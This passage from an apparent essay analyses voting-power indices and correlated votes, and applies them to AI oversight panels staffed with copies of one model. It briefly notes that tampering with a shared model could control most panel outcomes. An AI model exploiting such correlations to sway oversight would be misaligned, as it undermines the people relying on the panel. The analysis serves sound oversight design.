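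The loyalty figures also appear to be swapped. Zwillinger cites Washington Post data in which Democratic senators voted with their party 94% of the time and Republicans 84%, then sets the Republicans' cohesion to 0.94 and the Democrats' to 0.84. Independent figures in Brookings' *Party Unity Scores in Congressional Voting, 1954-2022* (2024) support the original order, with Senate Democrats at 94, 93 and 96% for 2011 to 2013 and Republicans at 88, 83 and 89%. In the abstract, Zwillinger asks how much more unified the Republicans would have to become to match the Democrats' power, which is a natural question only if the Republicans were the less united party.

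The published figures follow from the swapped values, so the swap was made in the calculation and is more than a misprint. Swapping the values back changes the first row of the table to roughly 0.29 for the Democrats, 0.48 for the Republicans and 0.22 for the Independents.

The swap also explains the surprising result. If Democrats are only 84% loyal and Republicans 94%, a Democratic motion can expect about 48 votes, and it reaches 60 roughly once in 6,400 attempts. When success is this unlikely, v is almost always far below one half, so the share in play is simply v, and each party's influence comes out at the probability that the motion passes, about 0.00016. The Independents' influence is nearly as large because their two votes make the difference in seven of every eight of those rare successes. Rescaling then turns three tiny and almost equal numbers into 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Nobody reading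 the rescaled figures could tell that the vote was practically hopeless. With the loyalty figures corrected, the motion passes about 32% of the time and the influences are around a thousand times larger. (It is then the Republicans' own motion that becomes hopeless, with about 42 expected votes.)

The Republicans' power of 0.35 is odd for another reason. Their leader opposes the motion, so it can pass only if enough Republicans defy the leader. The method counts this possible revolt as Republican power, and therefore as the leader's power. As a result, Zwillinger finds that the Republicans would gain power by becoming less united or by making the Democrats more united, even though either change would work against a Republican leader who wanted to block the motion.

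Scores like these can also overstate p for a panel. Brookings measured how often members voted with the majority of their own party, because a leader's private wishes don't appear in the voting record. This makes little difference in a large party. If 53 senators tossed coins, each would side with the party's majority about 55% of the time. The bias is much larger in a small cluster. If three AI systems vote independently, with even odds of yes or no, each will side with the majority of the three 75% of the time. Entering 0.75 as their cohesion would give them a correlation of 0.25 when the true value is zero. It is safer to measure the correlation between pairs directly and solve for p.

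### Teams that can win alone

Both parties in the Senate example have fewer than 60 votes, and Zwillinger's algorithm depends on this. It starts from Z = 1 and leaves out any outcome in which the team alone casts enough votes to meet the quota.

Suppose five of the seven seats on a panel that needs four yes votes go to perfect copies, which all vote yes half the time and all vote no otherwise. The copies control every decision. But they cast either five yes votes or none, and five is outside the algorithm's range, so v is zero for every Z it evaluates. The algorithm therefore assigns zero influence to the copies as well as to the two outsiders, who really are powerless, and the final rescaling divides zero by zero.

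The repair is simple. Let gⱼ be the probability that the team casts j votes, and n the most it can cast. For each Z from 0 to q − 1, calculate

v = g_(q−Z) + g_(q−Z+1) + … + gₙ

and then take the smaller of v and 1 − v as before. The influence polynomial gains a constant term for Z = 0, the case in which nobody else votes yes. With this amendment the five copies have an influence of 1/2, which corresponds to the Banzhaf measure of 1 that they ought to have. Oversight panels are small and operators may fill most seats with a single model, so a program that follows the original steps could easily go wrong in exactly the case where concentration is worst.

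### Whether a predictable voter has power

A harder problem is the rule that only votes "in play" count. The smaller of v and 1 − v is how often an observer would be wrong if they always predicted the more likely result, so voters who are harder to predict score higher, and a team certain to vote one way scores zero.

Zwillinger first reaches this rule through the standard formula, which gives 5/8 if A always votes yes. Because A had only 5/16 when voting by coin flip, Zwillinger concludes that 5/8 must be wrong. But A's Banzhaf measure was already 5/8 under coin-flip voting. The 5/16 included only A's decisive yes votes, which double when A always votes yes. A's power hasn't gone up, so the formula's result needs no correction.

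The better argument is about bargaining. Zwillinger argues that a politician who has already decided how to vote can't influence a bill, because its sponsors will change it only to win over the undecided. They have to court a voter who will supply the missing votes 60% of the time, but can give little attention to one who will do so 99% of the time. Gelman makes a similar remark about a committee split 90 to 10, where neither side needs to "woo the voters", but those members are powerless because the result isn't close. Under Gelman's definition, a member who is certain to vote yes in an otherwise evenly divided committee keeps all their power.

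Measuring bargaining makes sense in a legislature, where sponsors rewrite bills to collect votes. It fits an oversight panel poorly, because whoever submits a piece of code isn't supposed to be seeking the critics' votes. An operator wants to know how much the cluster changes the panel's decisions, and a predictable cluster can change them a lot. If three copies on the seven-seat panel approve everything, a proposal needs only one more yes from the other four members, and it passes 15 times in 16 if those four vote by independent coin tosses. If the copies voted that way too, it would pass half the time. Zwillinger's method gives the three copies no influence and divides all of the power among the other four members, even though they can now block a proposal only if all four vote no.

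A vote can also be easy to predict without being fixed in advance. Suppose a critic never makes a mistake and 99% of the scripts it reviews are sound. It will approve 99% of them, so v is 0.99 whenever one more vote would pass the script, and the method treats the critic as a politician whose mind is made up. Yet the critic's vote depends entirely on what it reads, and it would reject any flawed script. A critic that approved 99% of scripts at random would have the same polynomial. Zwillinger's probabilities describe how often a voter says yes, but the bargaining argument depends on how easily the voter's decision could be changed.

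### Cohesion between voters

A more recent line of work also adds cohesion to the Banzhaf index, but here cohesion means how well different voters get along. It began with the German parliament elected in 2013, in which the Social Democrats had 193 seats and the Left Party had 64. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index gave each party one sixth of the power. Lempp and Pitz (2017), in *Zur Messung von Fraktionsmacht*, thought this implausible, since hardly anybody expected the Left Party to enter government. They placed each party on a left–right scale from 0 to 1 and gave every coalition a coefficient equal to 1 minus the distance between its two most distant members. When they counted how often a party was decisive, they added up these coefficients instead of counting each coalition as one.

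Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, generalised the idea. They assign every coalition S a non-negative cohesion κ(S) and assume that its probability is proportional to κ(S)ᵇ, where the exponent b controls how much cohesion matters. A voter's power is the probability, given that the voter says yes, that the coalition wins but would lose without that voter. If every coalition has the same cohesion, this is the Banzhaf measure.

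One of their examples is the West German parliament elected in 1980, where any two of the three party groups had a majority. The liberal FDP stood between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. Pitz and Ferraz set the cohesion of a coalition to 1 / (1 + distance), using a ten-point scale, which comes to 1 for the FDP alone, 0.40 for the FDP with the Christian Democrats, 0.29 with the Social Democrats and 0.20 for all three. The FDP is decisive in the two-party coalitions, so with b = 1 its power is

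(0.40 + 0.29) / (1 + 0.40 + 0.29 + 0.20) = 0.36.

The same calculation gives the Christian Democrats 0.33 and the Social Democrats 0.29, whereas the ordinary Banzhaf measure would give each party 0.50. In 1982 the FDP moved to the right and changed partners. Pitz and Ferraz use the Shapley–Shubik version of the index for this case, and in that version the Social Democrats' share fell from 0.285 to 0.218 although no seats had changed hands.

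Pitz and Ferraz prove that any measure satisfying certain conditions must have this form, and they prove a matching result for the Shapley–Shubik index. They checked the proofs by computer in the proof language Lean. Most of the conditions are mild, for example that a voter who can never change an outcome has no power. But one requires that the odds between two coalitions depend only on the ratio of their cohesions, raised to a power. This is nearly the formula itself, so the theorem gives little reason to accept the formula, and Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that they assumed the power form. The theorem also does not determine b, and it takes the cohesion values as given.

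This approach differs from Zwillinger's in how it treats predictable voters. Pitz and Ferraz prove that a dictator, a voter who alone determines the outcome, has a power of 1 whatever the cohesion values are. Under Zwillinger's method, even with the amendment for large teams, a dictator who is certain to vote yes has no power.

Their French example bears on whether to fuse a cluster. The National Assembly elected in 2024 has 577 seats, so a majority is 289. Pitz and Ferraz suppose that the other parties refuse to work with either the far-right National Rally or the left. If the left-wing alliance counts as one bloc of 195 seats, the remaining parties have only 243, no majority is possible and every index is zero. If they split the alliance into a radical wing with 71 seats and a moderate wing with 124, and exclude only the radical wing along with the National Rally, the remaining parties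 have 367 seats. The moderate left then becomes the most powerful group in the Assembly, with an index of 0.38. Most of the findings about this parliament therefore depend on how Pitz and Ferraz group the parties before they calculate the index.

An operator could estimate the cohesion values from an AI panel's own records by setting κ(S) to the share of past cases in which exactly the members of S voted yes, and b to 1. For the seven-seat panel with three copies correlated at 0.6, this gives each outsider a power of 0.20, the same as the direct calculation, and each copy a power of 0.275. Perfect copies are a problem because Pitz and Ferraz require every voter to have positive cohesion when alone, and a copy that always votes with its twins is never the only one to vote yes. The method also needs a lot of data, because a panel of seven has 127 possible coalitions and most of them may never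 have occurred, whereas Zwillinger's team model describes a whole cluster with just L and p.

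## The view that power must be estimated from how members vote

An operator who has a panel's voting record can estimate power without an index or a model of cohesion. The record shows how often each combination of votes occurred, and the voting rule determines in which of those combinations a given member was decisive. The frequencies of those combinations add up to the member's actual chance of deciding an outcome:

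Pᵢ = sum of π(S) over all sets S of other members that lose without member i and win with i.

Here π(S) is the probability that the other members who vote yes are exactly those in S. If every S has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, this is the Banzhaf measure. Voting theorists call power a posteriori when it is based on observed behaviour and a priori when it is based on the voting rule alone.

People who prefer the estimate regard the coin-flip assumption as a false empirical claim. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue that power indices look like mathematical definitions but always depend on a statistical model of voting. Counting all combinations of votes equally assumes that they are equally likely.

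A member's power is the effect of changing that member's vote while all the others stay the same. Comparing how often proposals pass when the member votes yes with how often they pass when the member votes no can give a badly wrong estimate of this effect. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the example of a voter who has no power but always backs the expected winner. The comparison would make this voter look very influential.

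### Straffin's two models

In *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, Straffin (1977) asked what voting behaviour would produce each of the two classical indices. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i votes yes on a proposal. In Straffin's independence model, each pᵢ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. In the homogeneity model, described earlier, all members share a single random value p.

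When each member's draw is separate, members vote yes half the time on average and independently of one another, as if each flipped a fair coin. All combinations of votes are then equally likely, so a member's chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf measure.

With a shared draw, the probability that k particular members vote yes and the other n − 1 − k vote no is

∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dp = k!(n − 1 − k)! / n!.

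This is also the fraction of orderings of the n voters in which those k members come first and member i comes next. Summing it over the sets in which i is decisive therefore gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

The same model gives a correlation of 1/3 between any two votes. Given p, two members both vote yes with probability p², which averages 1/3 over the interval. Two independent fair votes would both be yes with probability 1/4. The difference, 1/12, is the covariance, and dividing it by 1/4, the variance of a single fair vote, gives 1/3.

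Straffin recommended the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies whose members judge proposals by common standards and the Banzhaf index for bodies whose members vote independently. This recommendation conflicts with Felsenthal and Machover's view that the Shapley–Shubik index measures shares of a prize. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) offers some support for Straffin by deriving the index from axioms that do not assume a fixed total of power. The main axiom requires that, in at least some games, a voter's power equal its average value after one randomly chosen voter becomes inactive. This is a plausible requirement for a measure of influence, and it does not involve a prize.

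Votes can also be correlated when the voters have no standards in common. Felsenthal and Machover's spatial proof, in which each voter backs the nearer of two policies, assumes a symmetric space such as a circle. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space*, show that in less balanced spaces even independent voters cast positively correlated votes. If voters and policies are all placed independently and uniformly at random on a line from 0 to 1, the correlation is 1/6. A proposal at one end of the line loses heavily to a status quo slightly nearer the middle, because most voters are between the status quo and the other end. Unrelated AI critics would likewise agree about a script that crashes on its first line.

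### A test on elections

Straffin's two models make very different predictions about large bodies. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters n, a voter's chance of being decisive is about √(2/(πn)) if everyone votes by independent coin flips, and exactly 1/n if everyone has the same probability p of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For nine voters these chances are 0.273 and 0.111. For 99 voters they are 0.080 and 0.010.

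Elections are too big for anyone to count decisive votes directly, but vote shares provide an indirect test. The chance of a tie among n voters is roughly f(½)/n, where f(½) is the probability density of the vote share at 50%. If each voter flips a coin, the vote share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so results bunch more tightly around 50% as n grows. The density at 50% then rises in proportion to √n, and the chance of a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n. If large elections are no closer in percentage terms than small ones, the density stays constant and the chance falls in proportion to 1/n.

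Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model of voting on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the winner's distance from 50% is proportional to nᵅ, where n is the number of voters. α would be −0.5 if votes were independent coin flips, and zero if the number of voters made no difference. The best fit was −0.16. They did the same for the US House and Senate, state legislatures and national elections in Europe, and every exponent was closer to zero than to −0.5. Overall, they put the exponent at roughly −0.1, which means the chance of a decisive vote falls like n to the power −0.9, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

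California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its results were hardly less variable, because voters move together when there is a recession, a scandal or a popular candidate. If California had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its results would have varied only about a sixth as much as Vermont's. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the swings by shifting each year's results so that the national vote was even, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. The fitted exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin flips predict.

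Real elections also tie less often than they would if people voted by tossing coins. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx counted about 20,000 contested elections to the US House over a century and found no ties. If 150,000 people had voted in each by tossing coins, about 40 would have ended in exact ties.

These findings bear on the defence of coin flips as an expression of ignorance. Gelman and colleagues agree that the designer of a voting system should ignore passing alliances; nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is reliably Republican. But they think an a priori model should still be right on average, and they point out that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes alike. A model in which every pair of voters has the same positive correlation is just as impartial between voters. This seems a good answer to Felsenthal and Machover,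 because a designer who has no idea which models will fill the seats may still have reason to expect their votes to be correlated.

However, the election data are little help in estimating the coin-flip model's error on a small panel. If votes have a correlation of 0.01, a voter among a million is about a hundredth as likely to be decisive as they would be if everyone voted by coin flip. On a panel of nine, the same correlation lowers a member's chance by about 4%. The model could therefore be useless for elections but acceptable for panels whose members are only slightly alike.

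### Approval rates and high quotas

Modelling votes as coin flips can also mislead when the quota is well above half. Some counties in New York State set their supervisors' voting weights so that each supervisor's Banzhaf power matches the population they represent. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Ontario County requested weights for votes that need a three-quarters majority. The town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, received 26.5% of the weight, enough to veto any proposal in those votes. Yet its Banzhaf power matched its population almost perfectly, because the index counts only the rare cases in which supervisors voting by coin flip come close to three quarters of the weight.

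De Raaij and colleagues suggest that each voter's probability of voting yes should equal the quota. On a nine-seat panel that needs seven approvals, this raises a member's chance of being decisive from 0.11 to 0.31. Their method solves the problem of odd weights, but it still assumes that votes are independent and uses no voting data. Raising an oversight panel's quota doesn't make its members more willing to approve, so an operator estimating how often a seat is decisive would do better to use the panel's actual approval rate.

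How often members approve proposals can affect their voting power more than any correlation between their votes. If each member of a nine-seat majority panel independently approves 90% of proposals, a member is decisive less than once in 200 votes, compared with about once in four if each approves 50%.

### Adding correlation to the calculation

*The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) calculates how far the Banzhaf measure is off when votes are correlated. The method starts from each member's probability of voting yes and the correlation between each pair of members' votes, both of which are easy to estimate from a voting record. These figures generally fit many different joint distributions. Eight voters have 256 possible combinations of votes, but their approval rates and pairwise correlations supply only 36 numbers. Kaniovski picks the distribution that fits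 those numbers and is closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences in probability.

In the game [6; 4, 2, 2, 1], the Banzhaf measures are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. When Kaniovski gives the smaller members correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with each other and 0.1 with the largest, the first three measures fall to 0.700, 0.225 and 0.225. The smallest member still has no power, because correlation changes how often each combination of votes occurs but cannot make a losing combination win.

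For equal votes, an odd number of members and simple majority rule, there is a neat formula. Suppose one member votes independently and the other m = n − 1 cast fair votes, with the same correlation c between every pair. Under Kaniovski's method, the probability of each combination of their votes is

(1/2ᵐ) × [1 + c × (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs)].

Positive correlation thus makes lopsided votes more likely and close votes less likely. The independent member is decisive when the others split evenly. An even split has m²/4 disagreeing pairs and m²/4 − m/2 agreeing pairs, so the difference is −m/2. This is the same for every even split, and the member's chance of being decisive is therefore

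Banzhaf measure × [1 − c(n − 1)/2].

On a nine-seat panel, a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes lowers the chance that any one member's vote is decisive from 0.273 to 0.164. The effect grows with the size of the panel because a larger panel has more pairs of members whose votes are correlated.

The formula stops working when c exceeds 2/(n − 1), since the probability of an even split would then be negative. For nine seats the limit is 0.25, where the formula puts the chance of being decisive at zero. Eight of nine real voters with a correlation of 0.25 can still split evenly. The formula gives zero because it is required to stay as close as possible to independence. Solving Kaniovski's optimisation numerically for higher correlations does not help, because the probability of an even split stays at zero.

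### Higher correlations

Straffin's homogeneity model suggests a way around the limit. Members still share one p for each proposal, but p follows a symmetric beta distribution with parameter a instead of a uniform one. When a is large, p is nearly always close to one half and the members are almost independent. When a is small, p is usually close to 0 or 1 and most votes are nearly unanimous. The correlation between two members is 1/(2a + 1), which is 1/3 for Straffin's uniform distribution (a = 1).

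The number of yes votes then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. On a panel of nine, the chance that exactly four of the other eight vote yes is

70 × [a(a + 1)(a + 2)(a + 3)]² / [2a(2a + 1)…(2a + 7)].

A correlation of 0.39 requires a = 0.78, and the chance comes to 0.098. The two methods compare as follows:

| Correlation | Kaniovski's formula | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
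| 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 0.10 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.152 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0.39 | – | 0.098 |
| 0.50 | – | 0.075 |
| 0.67 | – | 0.046 |

For a panel of similar AI systems, the beta-binomial model seems the better default. It rests on the plausible assumption that some cases are clearer than others and that this affects every member's vote. It also works for any positive correlation, including the very high correlations one would expect from repeated samples of a single model. But it treats all members as interchangeable, so it suits a panel filled from one model family better than a panel with a cluster and several outsiders.

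### Which index comes closer

*Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation* (Kaniovski and Das, 2015) compares both classical indices with the actual chance of being decisive in every possible voting game with up to six players. It uses Bahadur's parametrisation to build a joint distribution from approval rates and pairwise correlations, assuming no further correlations among three or more votes. When votes are fair, this gives the same distribution as the method above.

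The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both tended to overstate power when votes were positively correlated, but the Shapley–Shubik index was usually closer. *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory* (Kaniovski, 2013) reports that across the 7,828,353 games with six players, with about 3,300 probability models for each, the Banzhaf measure was too high by 0.154 on average and the Shapley–Shubik index by 0.034. With three players, the errors were only 0.048 and 0.022.

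These averages include approval rates near 0 and 1, so the error is not due to correlation alone. The correlations also go no higher than 0.4. The result is unsurprising in that range, since the Shapley–Shubik index has a built-in correlation of 1/3 and the Banzhaf measure has none. Kaniovski and Das conclude that the Banzhaf measure may be ideal for designing a voting body, while the Shapley–Shubik index is better for analysing an existing one. De Raaij and colleagues still call it contentious which index the evidence supports.

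### The Supreme Court

In *A Behavioural Power Index* (2007), Kaniovski and the economist Dennis Leech estimate power directly from votes on the US Supreme Court, which decides by simple majority. They measure a justice's power as the observed frequency of cases in which that justice's vote was decisive, adjusted to give equal weight to the cases in which the justice voted yes and those in which the justice voted no. They make this adjustment because they regard power as a capacity that people have whether or not they use it. The votes of the other eight justices keep their observed frequencies.

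They chose three benches, each a fixed group of nine justices, from the eras of Chief Justices Earl Warren, Warren Burger and William Rehnquist. The last column averages their results for individual justices:

| Bench | Cases | Combinations of votes seen, out of 512 | Average correlation | Average chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | 416 | 48 | 0.67 | 0.032 |
| Burger | 1,110 | 162 | 0.39 | 0.083 |
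| Rehnquist | 683 | 110 | 0.50 | 0.101 |

If the justices voted by coin flip, each would have a voting power of 0.273. The highest figure for any justice on any bench was 0.142. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each justice 0.111, which is also above all three averages but much closer to them. For the Burger bench, the beta-binomial model predicts 0.098, fairly close to the observed 0.083.

The model does worse on the Rehnquist bench, whose justices voted more alike on average than Burger's but were also more often decisive. It predicts an average probability of being decisive of 0.075, and the observed figure is a third higher. Rehnquist's bench had two fairly stable camps. Antonin Scalia's votes had a correlation of 0.87 with Clarence Thomas's but only 0.05 with John Paul Stevens's. The camps were close in size, so the justices often split five to four, which makes all five members of the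 majority decisive. The averages imply that such splits occurred in roughly 18% of the Rehnquist cases and 15% of the Burger cases. A panel divided between two model families could behave the same way, with highly correlated votes inside each family and many close results.

Kaniovski and Leech also calculate how many independent voters would produce as much variation in the share of yes votes as each bench did. This effective number of votes is 1.5 for the Warren bench, 2.2 for Burger's and 1.8 for Rehnquist's. It falls as the average correlation rises, so it too ranks Burger's bench above Rehnquist's and does not predict which justices were more often decisive.

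The figures for individual justices need some caution, because some names in the table may be attached to the wrong figures. Scalia has an index of 0.135 and Thomas 0.070, but their votes have a correlation of 0.87, so they would have disagreed in about 6% of cases. For their indices to differ this much, nearly all of those disagreements would have to fall in five-to-four decisions with Scalia in the majority. Mislabeled names would not affect the averages.

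### What pairwise correlations leave open

The Rehnquist bench shows that an average correlation can be a poor guide to power, and the possible error is larger than that example suggests. On another nine-member panel, votes are fair and every pair of members other than the ninth has a correlation of 0.39. If those eight are unanimous 47% of the time and split four to four, at random, the other 53%, the ninth member is decisive 53% of the time. But the eight could have the same approval rates and correlations without ever splitting evenly, and the ninth member would then never be decisive. Without further assumptions, a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with any power between 0 and 0.53.

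Whether correlation raises or lowers a member's power can depend on the assumptions. Suppose the other eight members of a nine-member panel each approve 75% of proposals, with a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair. If their votes were independent, the ninth member would be decisive 8.7% of the time. This falls to 4.5% under Kaniovski's nearest-distribution method, but rises to 10.4% under the parametrisation that Kaniovski and Das use and to 9.7% under the beta-binomial model.

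Correlation can raise a member's power on a panel that approves most proposals. Independent members who each approve 90% will almost never produce a close vote, but if they all find the same few cases doubtful, votes on those cases will often be close. With a correlation of 0.39, a member's beta-binomial chance of being decisive on such a panel is 0.028, about six times the figure for independent votes. Both figures are far below the Banzhaf measure of 0.273, which therefore still greatly overstates how often a member decides the result.

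### How much data an estimate needs

A full joint distribution would avoid these problems, but the number of combinations of votes doubles with every seat, from 512 with nine seats to 32,768 with fifteen. The Warren record has fewer cases than there are possible combinations, so a combination missing from it may be impossible or merely uncommon.

An operator interested only in the current voting rule needs much less data, because they can just count how often each member was decisive. With 400 cases, an estimate of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.03. Estimating a smaller chance takes more data. If a member's true chance of being decisive is 0.005, that member will be decisive in only about two of the 400 cases.

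The voting record must also come from a stable membership. Kaniovski and Leech found 228 different benches in their data, because justices retired or missed cases, and used only three. AI panels change members too, and a record of last month's models may be a poor guide to how their replacements vote. But an operator, unlike the Court, can run the new panel on a large set of stored cases.

Estimates of voting power depend on which cases the members vote on. Kaniovski and Leech noticed that unanimous votes for the party bringing the case were more common than unanimous votes against it, and suspected that the Court tends to accept petitions with a good chance of success. A set of easy test cases would make every member of an AI panel look powerless, since the vote would rarely be close. The estimates are reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble the actions the panel will later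 judge.

### Members who always agree

Even a complete and representative voting record can be misleading about a cluster. Kaniovski and Leech illustrate their index with the game [5; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1], in which the second and third members always vote alike and all voting patterns consistent with this are equally likely. They report that each of these two members has a power of 0.5, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 0.44, and conclude that voting together has made them stronger.

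Their formula gives a different number. When one of the two votes yes, that vote is decisive in four of the eight possible combinations, and when it votes no, in three of the eight. The average is 7/16, or 0.44, the same as the Banzhaf measure. The index does show that the outsiders lose power. The other two-vote member's power falls from 0.44 to 0.125, and each one-vote member's from 0.19 to 0.125.

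Yet the pair decides seven outcomes in eight. The index misses this because it measures the effect of one of the two changing its vote while the other does not, which never happens. The problem gets worse with more copies, and when all the members of a panel vote alike, no member is ever decisive.

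## The view that influence belongs to groups and to causes

Machover drew attention to this problem in a 2007 discussion note, *Voting power when voters' independence is not assumed*. In his example, five voters decide by simple majority and never split three to two. The other twelve combinations of votes, in which at least four voters agree, are equally likely.

No voter in this example is ever decisive, because the winning side always has at least one vote to spare. Machover thought it absurd to conclude that none of the five has any influence over the outcome. Their votes aren't very similar, since any two have a correlation of 1/3, the same as in Straffin's homogeneity model, where each of five voters is decisive one time in five.

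Machover's note also explains when the chance of being decisive is a good measure of influence. Suppose a voter says yes with probability p, independently of everyone else. The probability that a proposal passes is then

ψp + B,

where ψ is the voter's chance of being decisive and B is the probability that the proposal passes however they vote. Raising p by one percentage point raises the chance of passage by ψ points. This holds even if the other voters are correlated with each other, so it still applies to an independent outsider on a panel with a cluster. It fails for the members of the cluster.

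Counting how often a voter is on the winning side doesn't help either. Suppose a voter with no power shares all the opinions of a dictator. Both are on the winning side every time, but only the dictator has any influence. Machover suspected that the usual concept of power was "too individualistic" for voters who are not independent. The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens have since tried to replace it by tracing the causes of votes. Beisbart later tried, in work of his own, to replace it by measuring the power of groups.

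### What a group could do together

In *Groups Can Make a Difference* (2008), Beisbart credits the five-voter example to G. Wilmers. Beisbart calls a group decisive if its members could change the outcome by voting differently together. This means the proposal would pass if they all voted yes and fail if they all voted no, with everyone else voting as before. The group's power is the probability that it is decisive.

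Any two of Machover's five voters are decisive when one or two of the other three vote yes. This happens in six of the twelve combinations, three with a single yes vote among the others and three with a single no vote. The pair therefore has a power of 1/2, although neither member has any power alone.

A group's power depends only on how the voters outside it vote, so correlation inside the group does not affect it. On the seven-seat panel, three copies of one model have the same power as a bloc of three, which is 0.875 if the outsiders vote by coin toss. The figure is the same whether the copies' votes have a correlation of 1, 0.6 or zero, and it is the same for any three unrelated models. Under Zwillinger's method, the corresponding figure rose from 0.5 to 0.875 as the copies became more alike.

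Beisbart's measure describes what a group could do together, not how likely its members are to act together. Beisbart considers the objection that two voters who always oppose each other shouldn't count as a decisive pair, since they could change the outcome only by agreeing. Beisbart replies that the objection confuses having power with exercising it, a mistake the political theorist Peter Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. Two people who never agree still have the opportunity to do so. Morriss, however, thinks a group's power also depends on whether its members are able to coordinate. Beisbart's measure leaves this out, just as the Banzhaf measure leaves out any pressure on a voter to conform.

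For an AI panel, a group's power is best understood as a worst case. Someone who gained control of all three copies could decide seven outcomes in eight. Controlling three unrelated models would give them the same power, but they would have to gain control of each one separately. With copies, tampering with the one shared model might be enough. The group measure is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to replace one of the copies with a different model.

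### How many voters it takes

Beisbart also uses groups to measure the power of individuals, by asking how many voters it would take to change the outcome if a particular voter had to be one of them. A voter's first-rank power is the probability that they could change it alone, which is the ordinary chance of being decisive. Their second-rank power is the probability that they would need exactly one other voter, and so on. For a member of a five-seat panel under majority rule, the ranks are:

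| How the five vote | Alone | With one other | With two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Machover's example | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All five always agree | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to one, so a voter's total doesn't measure their power. Beisbart instead counts one voter as more powerful overall than another if the first is at least as likely to be able to change the outcome with a group of any given size or smaller, and more likely for at least one size. Some pairs of voters can't be ranked this way, because one is more often able to change the outcome alone and the other is more often able to change it with at most one partner.

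The ranks are useful when voters differ in how easily they say yes. Beisbart's example has five voters ordered from least to most liberal, and if one votes for a liberal proposal, everyone more liberal does too. Five critics who differed only in strictness would behave the same way. If every number of approvals from zero to five is equally likely, the middle critic is decisive 1/3 of the time and each of the others 1/6 of the time. The second rank separates the strictest critic, who could change the outcome alone or with one partner in 1/2 of cases, from the second strictest, who could do so in 2/3.

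The ranks can also distinguish two voting rules that give every member the same Banzhaf measure. Suppose a panel of four approves an action if any three members say yes. Another panel of four consists of two fixed pairs and approves an action if both members of either pair say yes. Each member has a Banzhaf measure of 3/8 on both panels. But if all four members say no, three votes must change for the first panel to approve the action, and only two for the second.

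A weakness of the higher ranks is that they credit voters who contribute nothing. A powerless voter and a dictator always form a decisive pair, so the powerless voter has a second-rank power of 1. Beisbart considered counting only groups that need the voter, but rejected this because the result would depend on how that voter had voted, while power is supposed to depend on the opportunities that other people's votes leave open.

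### The effect of changing one vote

Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, look instead at why votes are correlated. Five voters who always agree produce the same voting record whether they agree because four of them copy the fifth or because all five share the same political views. The fifth voter controls every outcome in the first case, while in the second none of them controls the others.

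Their measure is the average effect of changing one person's vote. Take the cases in which voter i says no, and find the probability that the proposal passes. Then change that vote to yes, let the change affect anyone who follows i, and calculate the probability again. Do the reverse for the cases in which i says yes. The voter's influence is

Dᵢ = P(i votes no) × [Q(pass if i had voted yes) − P(pass, given that i votes no)]
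+ P(i votes yes) × [P(pass, given that i votes yes) − Q(pass if i had voted no)],

where P is a probability from the actual pattern of votes and Q is a probability after the change. The change affects only what i's vote causes. Everything else, including the votes of people whom i follows, stays as it was.

Medical researchers call this an average treatment effect. Patients who choose a treatment may survive more often because they are richer than those who refuse it, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. The right comparison is between each patient's chance of survival with the treatment and without it.

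Bovens and Beisbart illustrate the measure with a three-judge court that decides by majority. They name the judges after Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg only as an aid to memory. Scalia and Ginsburg each vote yes half the time, independently of each other. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way 90% of the time.

When Scalia votes no, a proposal passes only if both Thomas and Ginsburg vote yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Scalia's vote changes to yes, Thomas will probably follow, and the proposal fails only if both of the others vote no, which also has probability 0.05. The change therefore raises the probability that the proposal passes by 0.9, from 0.05 to 0.95.

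When Thomas votes no, the proposal again passes with probability 0.05. But changing his vote to yes does not affect Scalia, who still votes no with probability 0.9. The proposal then fails only if Scalia and Ginsburg both vote no, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it passes with probability 0.55. Thomas's influence is therefore 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5.

Ginsburg's influence is only 0.1, because changing Ginsburg's vote from no to yes raises the chance of passage from 0.45 to 0.55. For each of the three judges, changing a yes vote to no lowers the chance of passage by the same amount that changing a no vote to yes raises it.

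Now suppose Thomas doesn't follow Scalia, but their votes have a correlation of ε because they share political views and respond to the same features of each proposal. Scalia and Thomas then each have an influence of 0.5, whatever the correlation, and Ginsburg has 0.5(1 − ε). If Scalia and Thomas agree 90% of the time, as before, ε is 0.8 and Ginsburg's influence is again 0.1. Every combination of votes is as common as it was when Thomas followed Scalia, but Scalia's influence has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5.

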